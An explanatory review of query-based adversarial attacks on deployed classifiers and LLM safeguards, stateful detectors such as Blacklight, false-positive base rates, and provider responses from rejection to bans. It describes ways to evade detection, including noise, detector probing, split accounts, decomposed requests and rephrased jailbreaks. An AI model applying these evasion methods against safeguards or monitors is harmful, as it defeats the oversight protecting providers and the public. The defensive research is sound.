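# Responding to Detected Attacks on Deployed Classifiers: Account Bans, Reports to Authorities and Forensic Analysis of Query Logs

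## How query attacks on classifiers work and how they are detected

A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into categories. Companies that offer one to outside users usually keep it on their own servers, so users can send inputs and receive answers but cannot look inside the model. Anyone who wants to make the classifier err therefore has to work by sending it queries, often thousands of them. The company sees every query, so it can notice when a sequence resembles an attack and act against the sender, with responses ranging from withholding one answer to calling the police. Which response is reasonable depends first on how the attacks work and what the detectors register.

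*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives image-recognition services and spam filters as examples of deployed classifiers. Image-recognition services such as Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision accept a picture and return a label. Outsiders cannot inspect a spam filter, but anyone with a mailbox can see whether a message ended up in the spam folder. Malware filters, which sort files into harmful and harmless, are in a similar position. A newer example is the safeguard classifier, which screens users' requests to an AI chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, for forbidden content such as instructions for building a weapon. If it returns "unsafe", the user gets a refusal.

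### Why an attacker needs many similar queries

A classifier gives each input x a label f(x). An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to an ordinary input x but gets a different label. Formally, d(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where d measures distance and ε is a small number. If ε is small enough, the true content cannot have changed. A photograph of a dog with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a dog. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues allowed no pixel value to change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a spam filter, the counterpart would be a message that reads the same to its victim but reaches the inbox.

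Someone who has the model's weights can compute x′ directly by calculating the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that increases the classifier's error fastest, and taking small steps in that direction. An outsider who receives only labels cannot compute the gradient but can estimate it. The label-only version of NES (natural evolution strategies) starts from a picture that already has the wrong label the attacker wants and gradually moves it towards the original picture while keeping that label. To choose each step, the attacker submits small random variations of the current picture and counts how many keep the label. At the default settings, each gradient estimate takes 200 queries, with fifty samples around each of four points. The Boundary Attack uses no gradients and instead follows the border between two labels in small random steps until it is close enough to the original picture.

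Either way, the attacker needs many queries. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, Chen and colleagues needed an average of 14,720 queries to produce one adversarial example with the Boundary Attack, and 325,200 with NES. Other attacks need fewer. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) measured medians from several hundred queries to tens of thousands, depending on the attack and the pictures. Nearly all of these queries are slight variations on one image, because estimating the border near a point requires samples near that point. In the sequences Li and colleagues examined, successive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than ordinary pictures are.

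An adversarial query is an input sent to make a classifier err, or to learn how to make it err. A query attack is a sequence of adversarial queries in which the sender uses earlier answers to choose each new query. Attempts to recognise adversarial inputs one at a time have a poor record. The sequence reveals much more, so a stateful detector stores past queries and compares each new one with them. If the resemblance is too strong, the detector flags the new query, which means that it is probably part of an attack but does not prove it.

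### Two detectors

The detector of Chen and colleagues keeps a separate buffer of recent queries for each user. It stores each picture as a list of 256 numbers computed by a small neural network, the encoder. They trained the encoder on pairs of pictures so that a picture and its rotated or shifted copy receive nearly the same numbers, while two different pictures receive distant ones. Pixel-by-pixel distance would be inadequate because a small rotation changes it greatly, so an attacker could use one to evade detection. It would also require the provider to store every picture whole, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

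When a new query arrives, the detector finds its 50 nearest neighbours in that account's buffer and averages their distances from the query. If the average falls below a threshold, it flags the query. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training set if someone submitted all of it in random order. Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same rate of false positives (flags on innocent queries), which makes the detector harder to evade. However, the detector cannot flag anything until it has stored that many queries, and the gain levels off beyond about 50. After a flag, the provider clears the buffer and bans the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query caused the ban.

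Blacklight, the system of Li and colleagues, compares each query with stored fingerprints of earlier queries from all accounts. To make a fingerprint, it rounds the picture's pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes, and arranges them in one long row, which has 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 picture. A window 20 numbers wide slides along the row one place at a time, producing 3,053 overlapping segments. Blacklight turns each segment into a hash, a scrambled value from which nobody can recover the segment, and mixes in a secret random number so that outsiders cannot predict the result. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the picture's fingerprint. Blacklight flags a new query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those in any one stored fingerprint.

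A change to a single number touches at most 20 of the 3,053 segments, so a slightly altered picture keeps nearly the whole fingerprint. Li and colleagues put a bound on the chance of a flag by treating the 50 hashes as a random draw from the full set. If two pictures differ in D of their hashes, that chance is at most

Σ C(3053 − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(3053, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The sum behaves almost like a switch. For two pictures with three quarters of their hashes in common it exceeds 99.9%, and for two with a quarter in common it is below 0.01%; rates measured on real pictures followed the bound closely. Matching is also cheap. A comparison with 100,000 stored fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, which is why Blacklight can afford one memory for all users. The provider empties that memory every day or two.

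### Noticing an attack and covering it

In tests by Li and colleagues, both systems detected the attacks before they succeeded, but they differed greatly in detection coverage, the share of an attack's queries that a detector flags. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector flagged between 1.0% and 1.8% of the queries. Blacklight flagged 68.8% for the Boundary Attack and more than 96% for each of the other four.

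The low figure largely reflects a limit on how many flags the 2019 detector can raise. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain this limit in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, which applies the same detector to attackers who hijack an image classifier to do some other task. The detector needs k stored queries before it can judge the next one, and it empties its buffer after each flag, so it can raise at most Q/(k + 1) flags from Q queries. For k = 50, that is one query in 51, or just under 2%. In the original experiments, the Boundary Attack made 14,720 queries, which allow at most 288 flags, and Chen and colleagues counted 288. The detector therefore flagged the attack at practically every opportunity. Li and colleagues attribute the clearing to the computation needed to compare queries, while Zheng and colleagues defend it as realistic because a banned attacker returns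 under a new account that the provider cannot connect with the old one, and both may be right.

The coverage a detector needs, meaning the share of attack queries it flags, depends on how the provider responds. An account ban needs only one flag per account, so it can work with low coverage if accounts are expensive to replace. If each new account requires a new phone number or credit card, 288 flags can force the attacker to replace up to 288 accounts, even if the other 14,432 queries go unflagged. Rejecting flagged queries or giving false answers to them requires high coverage. If the provider rejects flagged queries at 2% coverage, 49 of every 50 answers still reach the attacker, who can carry on. At 98% coverage, only one in 50 does, and the search for the classifier's decision boundary stalls.

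### What the detectors cannot see

Neither system can detect an attack prepared without querying the classifier. An adversarial example built to fool one model often fools another model trained for the same task, a property called transferability. An attacker can therefore train a private surrogate model, compute the adversarial example on it, and send the deployed classifier only the finished input, leaving no sequence of queries to detect. Chen and colleagues call such offline attacks surprisingly effective, though not certain to succeed, while Li and colleagues consider their success rates low, particularly against large models and when the attacker wants one specific wrong label. Both groups recommend training the classifier in advance on adversarial examples taken from other models.

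In a mixed attack, the attacker develops most of the attack on a surrogate and queries the deployed classifier only to refine it. Zheng and colleagues found that this reduced the number of queries and made the attack more successful, although their detector still caught enough of it to be a deterrent. Attackers can also disguise their queries. Chen and colleagues tested this by shifting, rotating or brightening each picture before sending it, and their detector still flagged every such variant of NES at least a hundred times on average. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a later attack, OARS, that evades detection better. It first probes the detector to learn how much random change a query needs to pass, then attacks with queries changed by that much. To catch them, a similarity detector has to treat weaker resemblances as suspicious,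 which makes it flag more innocent users.

Lee and colleagues try to resolve this dilemma with a second test. Their detector first groups similar queries using a loose similarity check, with secret randomness in the rounding to make the check harder to probe. Once a group has at least 15 members, the detector examines how the classifier's confidence in one label changes over the group. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the confidence drifts. Stills from a surveillance camera look just as similar, but their confidence should only fluctuate randomly. The detector distinguishes the two with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for correlation over time. It found between 98% and 100% of the attack queries, with average false positive rates of zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Blacklight at its default settings had a rate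 of 0.42 on ImageNet. In that comparison, Lee and colleagues had shuffled the camera stills, which removes any order in time. A separate test with successive stills also produced no false flags, so the result probably does not depend on the shuffling.

### From images to chatbots

Most of this research concerns images, but the idea applies more generally. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), another defence based on query history, cites MalProtect, a stateful system for malware detectors. The idea has to be adapted for safeguard classifiers. A user can change nearly every word of a forbidden request while keeping the same aim, so similarity between raw inputs is a poor sign of an attack, and repeated blocked requests are a better one. Someone who keeps rephrasing a refused request, then presents it as fiction, is doing with words roughly what the Boundary Attack does with pixels. *SpecGuard*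 (2026), a monitor for long conversations, uses signals that include persistence with one goal, requests to rephrase, and escalation after a partial answer.

Detection also improves when the detector considers a user's earlier messages. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares scoring each message by itself with scoring it together with everything the user wrote before, using the same conversations. With the history, accuracy rose from 77% to 89%, and the share of harmless conversations that the detector flagged fell from 51% to 22%, which is still high.

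A careful attacker may never trigger a block. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a forbidden task into questions that are each harmless, then combines the answers. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard, an openly available safeguard classifier, on such questions. They measured its AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60, and 0.76 after extra training on this kind of attack.

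They then judged each user as a whole instead of each prompt. Their detector scores every prompt, keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones regardless of age, and gives these to a language model that decides whether the user looks harmful. With Llama-3-70B, the larger of two models used as judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86; with the smaller model it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Because the detector keeps the most suspicious prompts rather than the latest, an attacker can't displace them by sending harmless ones. However, an attacker who hid the harmful prompts among enough innocent ones could still increase false positives considerably. The scheme also works only if the provider can link a user's queries to one stable account.

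Monitors can also fail to flag misuse at the right time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on records of AI agents, which are chatbots that can also act through tools such as email. They checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it completed the harmful goal. On split-up requests, the best monitors separated harmful from harmless runs very well when a flag anywhere counted (an AUC of 0.95), but all of them did poorly at raising the first flag inside that interval. A late flag can still justify a ban or an investigation, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

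### Attacks spread over many accounts

Detectors that judge one account at a time fail when an attacker divides the queries among Sybil accounts, which one actor controls but which look like separate users. Blacklight's memory is shared across accounts, so it can catch divided queries when the images are nearly identical. For chatbots, the work is more recent and mostly concerns model extraction, in which the attacker collects answers to train a copy of the model. The copy can also serve as a surrogate for offline attacks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whole windows of mixed traffic, rather than individual accounts, against the normal pattern of innocent traffic.

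In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026), an independent researcher working alone, tests a monitor that looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. The final test, run once, used 17 weeks of held-out real chat traffic with simulated attackers added. The monitor caught simple campaigns run through 50 accounts in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. In earlier trials, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing. However, the monitor can detect a campaign only if it is more distinctive than that week's most distinctive group of ordinary users, and a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks just like an attacker. Attackers also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the final test. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive, and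 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would be a share of only 0.05%. Large services therefore still lack a proven way to detect a patient attacker who uses many accounts.

### The possible responses

Li and colleagues weigh up rejecting queries, misleading the sender and banning the account; Lee and colleagues add forensic investigation and reports to the authorities, in half a sentence. With the remaining options put in their places, a provider that holds a flag can do the following, from the mildest response to the most severe:

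- reject the flagged query and answer the rest as usual;
- slow the sender down by limiting the number of queries;
- mislead the sender with deliberately false answers;
- ban the account, for a time or for good;
- reconstruct the attack from the query log, the stored record of queries, answers, times and account data;
- identify the person or group behind the account and take them to court;
- report the user to the authorities.

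## What a flag proves about a query, an account and a person

A provider that bans or reports a user because of a flag draws five conclusions at once:

- the query resembles other queries;
- the sequence it belongs to is an attack;
- the account holder sent it;
- the holder meant harm;
- harm is likely.

The detector measures only the resemblance. The other four conclusions are inferences, and each adds uncertainty. If each is 90% likely to hold when those before it do, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

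### From resemblance to harm

A match shows only an approximate resemblance, because detectors compare fingerprints or encodings instead of whole pictures. Li and colleagues had to widen Blacklight's sliding window from 20 numbers to 50 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because so much of every picture is black background. Blacklight also compares queries across all users, so if a thousand people upload the same popular photograph, every upload after the first can match even though no user sent two similar pictures. The provider should therefore check the stored query that produced the match and the account it came from. Safeguard classifiers have a similar weakness. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) finds that specialised ones flag text built like known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and miss harmful requests in an unfamiliar form.

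To conclude that a sequence of queries is an attack, the provider needs signs that each query depended on earlier answers. The drift in confidence that Lee and colleagues test for is one such sign. Another is a large number of queries for which the classifier's two most likely labels are almost equally probable, since an attacker searches for the boundary between labels there. An app that resends a photograph after a lost connection produces neither sign.

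Anyone with an account's credentials can use it, so the queries do not show who sent them. Software usually identifies itself with an access key, a string of characters sent with each query, and anyone who finds a leaked key can send queries in the holder's name. Login times, network addresses and a sudden change in the account's behaviour can suggest that someone else sent the queries, but they seldom prove that the holder did.

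Intent is even harder to establish. A paid security tester carries out a real attack from their own account but means no harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers invited by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, made about 198,000 attempts to break the final version of its safeguard classifiers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a notice to software developers, lists penetration testing (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses), malware analysis and large-scale scanning as defensive work that uses the same techniques as real attacks. Telling this work from a malicious attack usually requires evidence beyond the text of the queries, such as a contract or a verified identity.

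Finally, a malicious attack may yield nothing useful. In those 198,000 attempts, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability, a method that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Disguising a question to evade a classifier can also make the answer less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised harmless graduate-level science questions using two methods of the kind attackers use, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. To judge whether harm is likely, a provider has to know what the user obtained and what they could do with it.

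### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a service has one million accounts that send 1,000 queries each, and 100 of the accounts belong to attackers. Each innocent query has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged. Chen and colleagues set their detector to this false positive rate and cite earlier work on adversarial examples that accepted about 5%. They add in a footnote that detectors used in practice may need a rate below 0.1%.

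About 37% of innocent accounts (0.999^1000) would send 1,000 queries without a flag, and the other 63% would receive at least one. A provider that bans at the first flag, as in the 2019 design, would ban about 632,000 innocent users along with the 100 attackers, so only about one banned account in 6,300 would belong to an attacker. The number of innocent users banned might be lower for that detector, because one account's buffer holds far fewer pictures than the training set behind the 0.1% figure and should produce fewer chance matches.

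The obvious remedy is to wait for more flags. The chance that an innocent account collects at least m flags in n queries, with a false positive rate of p, is

P(X ≥ m) = 1 − Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to m − 1.

Banning accounts at five flags would wrongly ban 0.36% of innocent users, or about 3,640 people. At ten flags, the chance of a wrongful ban falls to roughly one in nine million per user, or 0.1 expected wrongful bans across the whole service. An attack that triggers one flag every 51 queries, the maximum rate for the 2019 detector, reaches five flags after 255 queries and ten after about 510, which is less than 4% of the queries in an average Boundary Attack. If each of the 100 attackers stays on one account, attackers make up 0.016% of banned accounts with a threshold of one flag, 2.7% with five and 99.9% with ten.

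Laboratory tests hide this effect because they often contain as many harmful inputs as harmless ones. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text filter, therefore recalculates precision (the share of flags that are correct) for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. In the example, attackers make up 0.01% of accounts, a hundredth of the lowest of these rates.

### Published error rates

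Providers have published some figures on how safeguard classifiers perform on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 conversations. In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that the later system would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure includes correct refusals, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of queries.

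The table repeats the calculation with these rates, treating the 2025 figure as a rate per query although it comes from whole conversations.

| Flags needed for a ban | Innocent users banned at 0.05% | At 0.1% | At 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 393,500 | 632,200 | 977,700 |
| 5 | 170 | 3,640 | 332,000 |
| 10 | fewer than 0.001 | 0.1 | 5,700 |

Even at the best published rate, banning an account after one flag would be indefensible. In the table, raising the rate from 0.05% to 0.38%, less than eightfold, multiplies the wrongful bans under a five-flag rule by almost 2,000. A provider would have to keep measuring the rate, because it changes when the provider retrains a classifier. After complaints about restrictions on Fable 5, one of its newer models, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it adapted the classifiers to new threats.

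Rates also come in different units. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic says that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answers in place of the one the user chose. If the figure were exactly 5% and a session held 20 independent queries, the rate per query would be about 0.26%. The true rate can also be above zero when the reported rate is zero. Lee and colleagues' detector flagged none of 300 innocent sequences on each of two picture collections, but by the Wilson method, which *SITO* uses for its error margins, 0 out of 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3% per sequence.

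Nor can a provider lower the rate for free. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive a ceiling on what similarity detectors can catch:

detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ r · M / (1 − α)).

Here α is the false positive rate, ‖δ‖ the size of the random change an attacker makes to a picture, M the average distance between two innocent queries, and r a measure of how unevenly the detector's encoding stretches distances. The ceiling falls as attackers add more noise and as innocent queries become more alike. It is too loose for choosing a threshold, since raising α from 0 to 1% hardly changes it. Their measurements, which estimated false positive rates for Blacklight and a similar detector on up to a million pictures, are more persuasive. Higher detection rates always came with more false positives.

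Li and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold for a flag from 25 matching hashes to 15, which raised its detection rate from 40% to 95% for Boundary Attacks that were allowed changes four times the usual size. The false positive rate rose from 0.0% to 0.74%, which they call a small increase. In the example, that rate would give the average innocent account more than seven flags, and about a fifth of innocent accounts would reach ten.

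### Why false flags cluster

These calculations assume that false flags on queries from the same user are independent. In practice they rarely are, because whatever made one query look suspicious usually applies to the next one too.

Security cameras are the clearest example of harmless queries being flagged. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 successive camera stills. At its default settings, it flagged all 100 in their CIFAR-10 test and 96 in their ImageNet test. For sequences of noisy copies of one picture, which resemble repeated uploads, it flagged 97 and 76 of 100, respectively. A version tuned for accuracy flagged none of these sequences, but it caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attack sequences.

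Video frames raise the same problem, and checking for drift in the classifier's confidence may not always solve it. As a car approaches a camera, confidence in the label "car" could rise steadily, much as it might in an attack. The check's clean result on successive camera stills may therefore not hold for video with such steady movement.

A large customer can collect flags without sending anything unusual. If 400 employees share one company account and send 1,000 queries each, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 400 false flags, even if every flag is independent. False flags also accumulate as an account ages, so one that sends 1,000 queries a month can expect 12 in a year. A flag-count rule therefore has to count flags per thousand queries, but an attacker can lower that rate by sending innocent queries.

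Correct flags can still mislead investigators about an account holder if the access key was stolen or the holder is a paid security tester. Each further flag makes it more certain that an attack is under way, but is not evidence of whether the holder sent the queries or meant harm.

The calculation also fails when false positives cluster in a few accounts. Suppose one account in a thousand carries a camera feed that the 2019 detector flags at every opportunity, and no other innocent account receives any flags. Each camera account then collects 19 flags from 1,000 queries, exactly as many as an attacker. The average false positive rate is only 0.0019%, about one-fiftieth of the earlier rate, yet a ten-flag rule bans 1,000 innocent users along with the 100 attackers. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because one high enough to spare the camera accounts would also miss the attackers.

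Safeguard classifiers show the same pattern by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Fable 5 by the evaluation firm Vals AI. When the firm counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%. Someone who asks mostly about chemistry or biology faces a much higher error rate than the average user.

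Some flags on harmless queries are deliberate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of very likely harmless ones, because misuse could be catastrophic. In Anthropic's tests, an August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks, which send flagged queries to another model, by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches what the old one rightly caught, most of the earlier biology flags were on queries that Anthropic now accepts. Such a flag is an acceptable reason to send a question to another model, but it is poor evidence against the person who asked it.

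Providers do count flags against accounts, however. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post about OpenAI's programming assistant, reports that repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests to a less capable model. The post also cites dozens of user reports of false positives, which suggest that false positives do occur but cannot show how often.

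### What human review can repair

A reviewer who opens the flagged queries and finds a car park photographed once a second can close the case immediately, but only if the provider has kept the pictures. The image detectors keep only hashes or encodings, which protects users' privacy. To make flags reviewable, the provider must therefore log whole pictures and give up some of that protection.

Review is also too slow to replace a threshold. Checking the example's roughly one million false flags at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the innocent accounts they reviewed, about 6,300 innocent users would lose their accounts under a one-flag rule, compared with 36 under a five-flag rule. Review works best on a short list already narrowed by other evidence.

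Human review helps least when the content is ambiguous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A question about those components reads the same whether a pharmacologist or a poisoner asks it, and Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A reviewer who has only the text is likely to make the same mistake as the classifier. Identity checks add information about who is asking, which is why OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offers security professionals a separate route to its models, but they don't prove what a verified person intends.

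### Stronger evidence for more severe responses

How much evidence a response needs depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the conclusions behind the response are true, B the harm it prevents if they are, and C the harm it does if they are not. The response is worthwhile only if pB > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C).

Rejecting a single query does an innocent user little harm, as Li and colleagues point out, but a ban makes every false positive more harmful. If a wrongful rejection does a hundredth of the harm that a justified one prevents, a 1% probability of an attack is enough to justify rejecting the query. If a wrongful ban does as much harm as a justified one prevents, the probability that the account belongs to an attacker must exceed 50%. In the example with independent flags, an account with at least five flags has a 2.7% chance of belonging to an attacker.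 That would justify rejecting its suspicious queries or reviewing the account, but not banning it.

Irreversible responses need more evidence because a provider that later learns it was wrong cannot undo the damage. It can lift a suspension as soon as it finds the mistake, but a police investigation may continue after the provider has withdrawn its suspicion. More severe responses also depend on more of the five conclusions. Disabling a stolen key is right even if its holder is innocent, but a permanent ban on a person assumes that this person sent the queries, and a report to the authorities usually also assumes intent and likely harm.

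A possible catastrophe raises B and so lowers the evidence required, as in Anthropic's decision on biology. But B should include only the harm that a milder response would fail to prevent. If a fallback already keeps dangerous information from the user, a ban has to be justified by the harm the user might still do. OpenAI is moving in this direction with its plan to replace account-level checks with checks on individual requests in most cases.

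The main objection to waiting is that an attack may finish first. The two fastest attacks that Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 needed medians of 760 and 957 queries. A rule that bans an account after ten flags from the 2019 detector would stop both at about 510 queries, but only if the attacker used one account. If the attacker split the queries equally between two accounts, even the longer attack would leave each account with nine flags, and neither would be banned.

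High detection coverage removes most of this difficulty. Blacklight raised its first flag after an average of two to six queries in four of the five attacks on CIFAR-10, and at its measured coverage ten flags would follow within about 15 queries. With low coverage, the provider can act provisionally. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity that has reached certain thresholds. In the earlier example, a suspension at five flags would interrupt an attack after 255 queries, but would also lock out about 3,640 innocent users until someone had checked their accounts. Counting flags cannot stop a jailbreak that works on the first attempt, so the provider has to block the query or its answer immediately.

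## Rejecting, slowing or misleading the sender

A provider with too little evidence to ban an account can still withhold the answer to a flagged query, delay it, charge for it, or give a false one. These responses leave the account open, so users flagged by mistake keep their accounts, but attackers can keep trying. They work only if the answers an attacker still gets are too few or too poor to finish the attack.

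### Rejecting every flagged query

Li and colleagues chose rejection for Blacklight because they expect attackers to own many accounts. Rejection depends only on the query, so the provider doesn't need to know which accounts belong together. An innocent user whose picture matches an earlier one loses only one answer. Rejection can stop an attack only if detection coverage is high.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with five attacks, using 100 starting pictures for each. The attacks were the Boundary Attack; HSJA, a faster descendant of it; the label-only version of NES; a version of NES that also sees the classifier's probabilities; and ECO, which searches over a limited set of pixel changes instead of estimating a gradient. Each attack ran until it succeeded or had sent 100,000 queries, continuing after every rejection as an attacker with spare accounts would.

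| Attack | Coverage, 2019 detector | Coverage, Blacklight | Attacker success, 2019 detector | Attacker success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with probabilities | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HSJA | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison is harsh on the 2019 detector, whose inventors meant every flag to close an account.

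A simple model explains part of the difference. If the detector flags a random share c of an attack's queries, an attacker who needs n answers has to send about n/(1 − c) queries. At 1.8% coverage, that is less than 2% more queries. ECO normally needs a median of 760 queries, and at 99.6% coverage it would need 190,000, well beyond the test's limit. But by the same formula, the Boundary Attack should succeed against Blacklight after about 6,700 queries and HSJA after about 26,600, and neither ever did. The flags therefore probably don't fall at random. Queries escape when they differ from earlier ones, which is most likely at the start of a search. Near the end, when the attacker needs fine detail, the queries are most alike and Blacklight rejects nearly all of them.

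No attack succeeded against Blacklight on handwritten digits, traffic signs or ImageNet either. Those results are weaker evidence because, in seven of the fifteen combinations of attack and dataset, fewer than half the attacks finish within 100,000 queries even without Blacklight.

An attacker who knows that Blacklight regularly empties its memory can stop at each rejection, wait for the reset and continue. Li and colleagues simulated this strategy 100 times for each attack on CIFAR-10. The fastest attack, HSJA, needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years if the provider resets the memory daily. Label-only NES would need about 180 years. These times are for one picture. Blacklight rarely matches different pictures to each other, so a patient attacker could attack a hundred pictures in parallel and finish in the same three years if the classifier didn't change.

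Later attacks that adapt to the detector have weakened these results, as Lee and colleagues report.

Some innocent users also lose more than one answer. A rejected photograph will match the stored fingerprint again if it is resent, so retrying is useless until the next reset. A customer whose security camera produces near-identical stills could lose most of the service, although the account would remain open.

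### Why adding noise costs the attacker too

An attacker can make queries less alike by adding random noise to each one. Hooda and colleagues begin their analysis of this contest with a toy model, which is easiest to follow if a picture is a single number. The detector rounds that number to the nearest integer and flags any query that rounds to the same value as an earlier one. Each innocent picture lies near an integer of its own. Occasionally one strays across a rounding border into another picture's interval, which produces a false positive with probability α. The attacker keeps querying the same picture with noise of standard deviation β. In that case,

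detection rate ≤ 1 − 2 · (1 − Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − α),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The expression 2 · (1 − Φ(0.5/β)) is the chance that the noise carries a picture from the middle of its interval across a border. With β = 0.5 and no false positives, the detector can catch at most 68% of the noisy queries. With β = 1 it can catch at most 38%. Accepting a false positive rate of 10% raises these ceilings only to 71% and 44%, so a provider can't buy back much of what the noise takes away.

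The trend carries over to real detectors, but these percentages do not, because real pictures consist of thousands of numbers. When Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector, noisier queries were harder to catch at any given false positive rate.

However, noise also makes the attacker's measurements less accurate. Hooda and colleagues found that a gradient estimated from noisier queries increased the classifier's error less. Li and colleagues tested whole attacks, with 20 runs per setting. The success rate of NES with probabilities fell from 85% with very slight noise (a standard deviation of 0.0001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) to 15% at 0.005 and zero at 0.01. The Boundary Attack still succeeded in 45% of runs at 0.01, but failed completely at 0.05. Blacklight flagged at least one query in every successful attack, but this doesn't show that rejecting flagged queries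 would have stopped those attacks.

Targeted changes are more efficient than noise. An attacker who knew all of Blacklight's settings except its secret random number could alter just enough pixels to keep each query at the matching threshold. In a test on the two fastest attacks, the accumulated changes exceeded the permitted distance from the original picture after 533 queries, not far short of the 760 that ECO typically needs.

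### Rate limits, prices and puzzles

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account may send in a given time. At 1,000 a day, a Boundary Attack of 14,720 queries would take 15 days. Ten accounts would cut that to a day and a half, and an attack that needs 760 queries would finish on the first day with one account. The same limit would make the service unusable for a customer with 50,000 photographs to sort each day. A limit on similar queries targets attackers more precisely. Blacklight's daily reset works much like such a limit, since the HSJA attacker who waited for resets got little more than one query a day past Blacklight, regardless of the number of accounts.

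A provider can also make attacks expensive. With a flat price per query, attackers save nothing by splitting the work among accounts. A price that rises with an account's usage deters long attacks more strongly, but it penalises large customers and gives attackers a reason to open new accounts.

Anthropic began charging for some refused requests in 2026. According to the June version of its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, a request that a safeguard classifier refused before any output was free and did not count against rate limits, so attackers could test the classifiers at no charge. By September, Anthropic was billing such refusals in three areas "to disrupt coordinated attacks", according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. These were biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation (extracting a model's reasoning, for example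 to train a copy). Anthropic chose them because its false positive rates are lowest there, which makes sense because users who are wrongly refused now pay for the mistake. Cybersecurity refusals are still free if they arrive before any output. The charge for a single short request is probably too small to deter anyone who doesn't need to send thousands.

A computational puzzle slows the sender by using up computing time. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) attach such a puzzle to the answers a user receives. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer has to find an ending that gives the whole string a hash beginning with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero bit doubles the work, but the server needs to compute only one hash to check the solution.

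The server makes the puzzle harder for users who seem to be extracting a lot of information. To estimate how much each answer reveals, it trains a committee of models on the classifier's training data (50 of them for CIFAR-10) and has them vote on the query's label. The more they disagree, the more the answer reveals. The server adds up these estimates for each user and compares the total with an ordinary user's expected total after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows as 1.0075ˣ, where x is the difference between the two totals, so it doubles with every 93 units.

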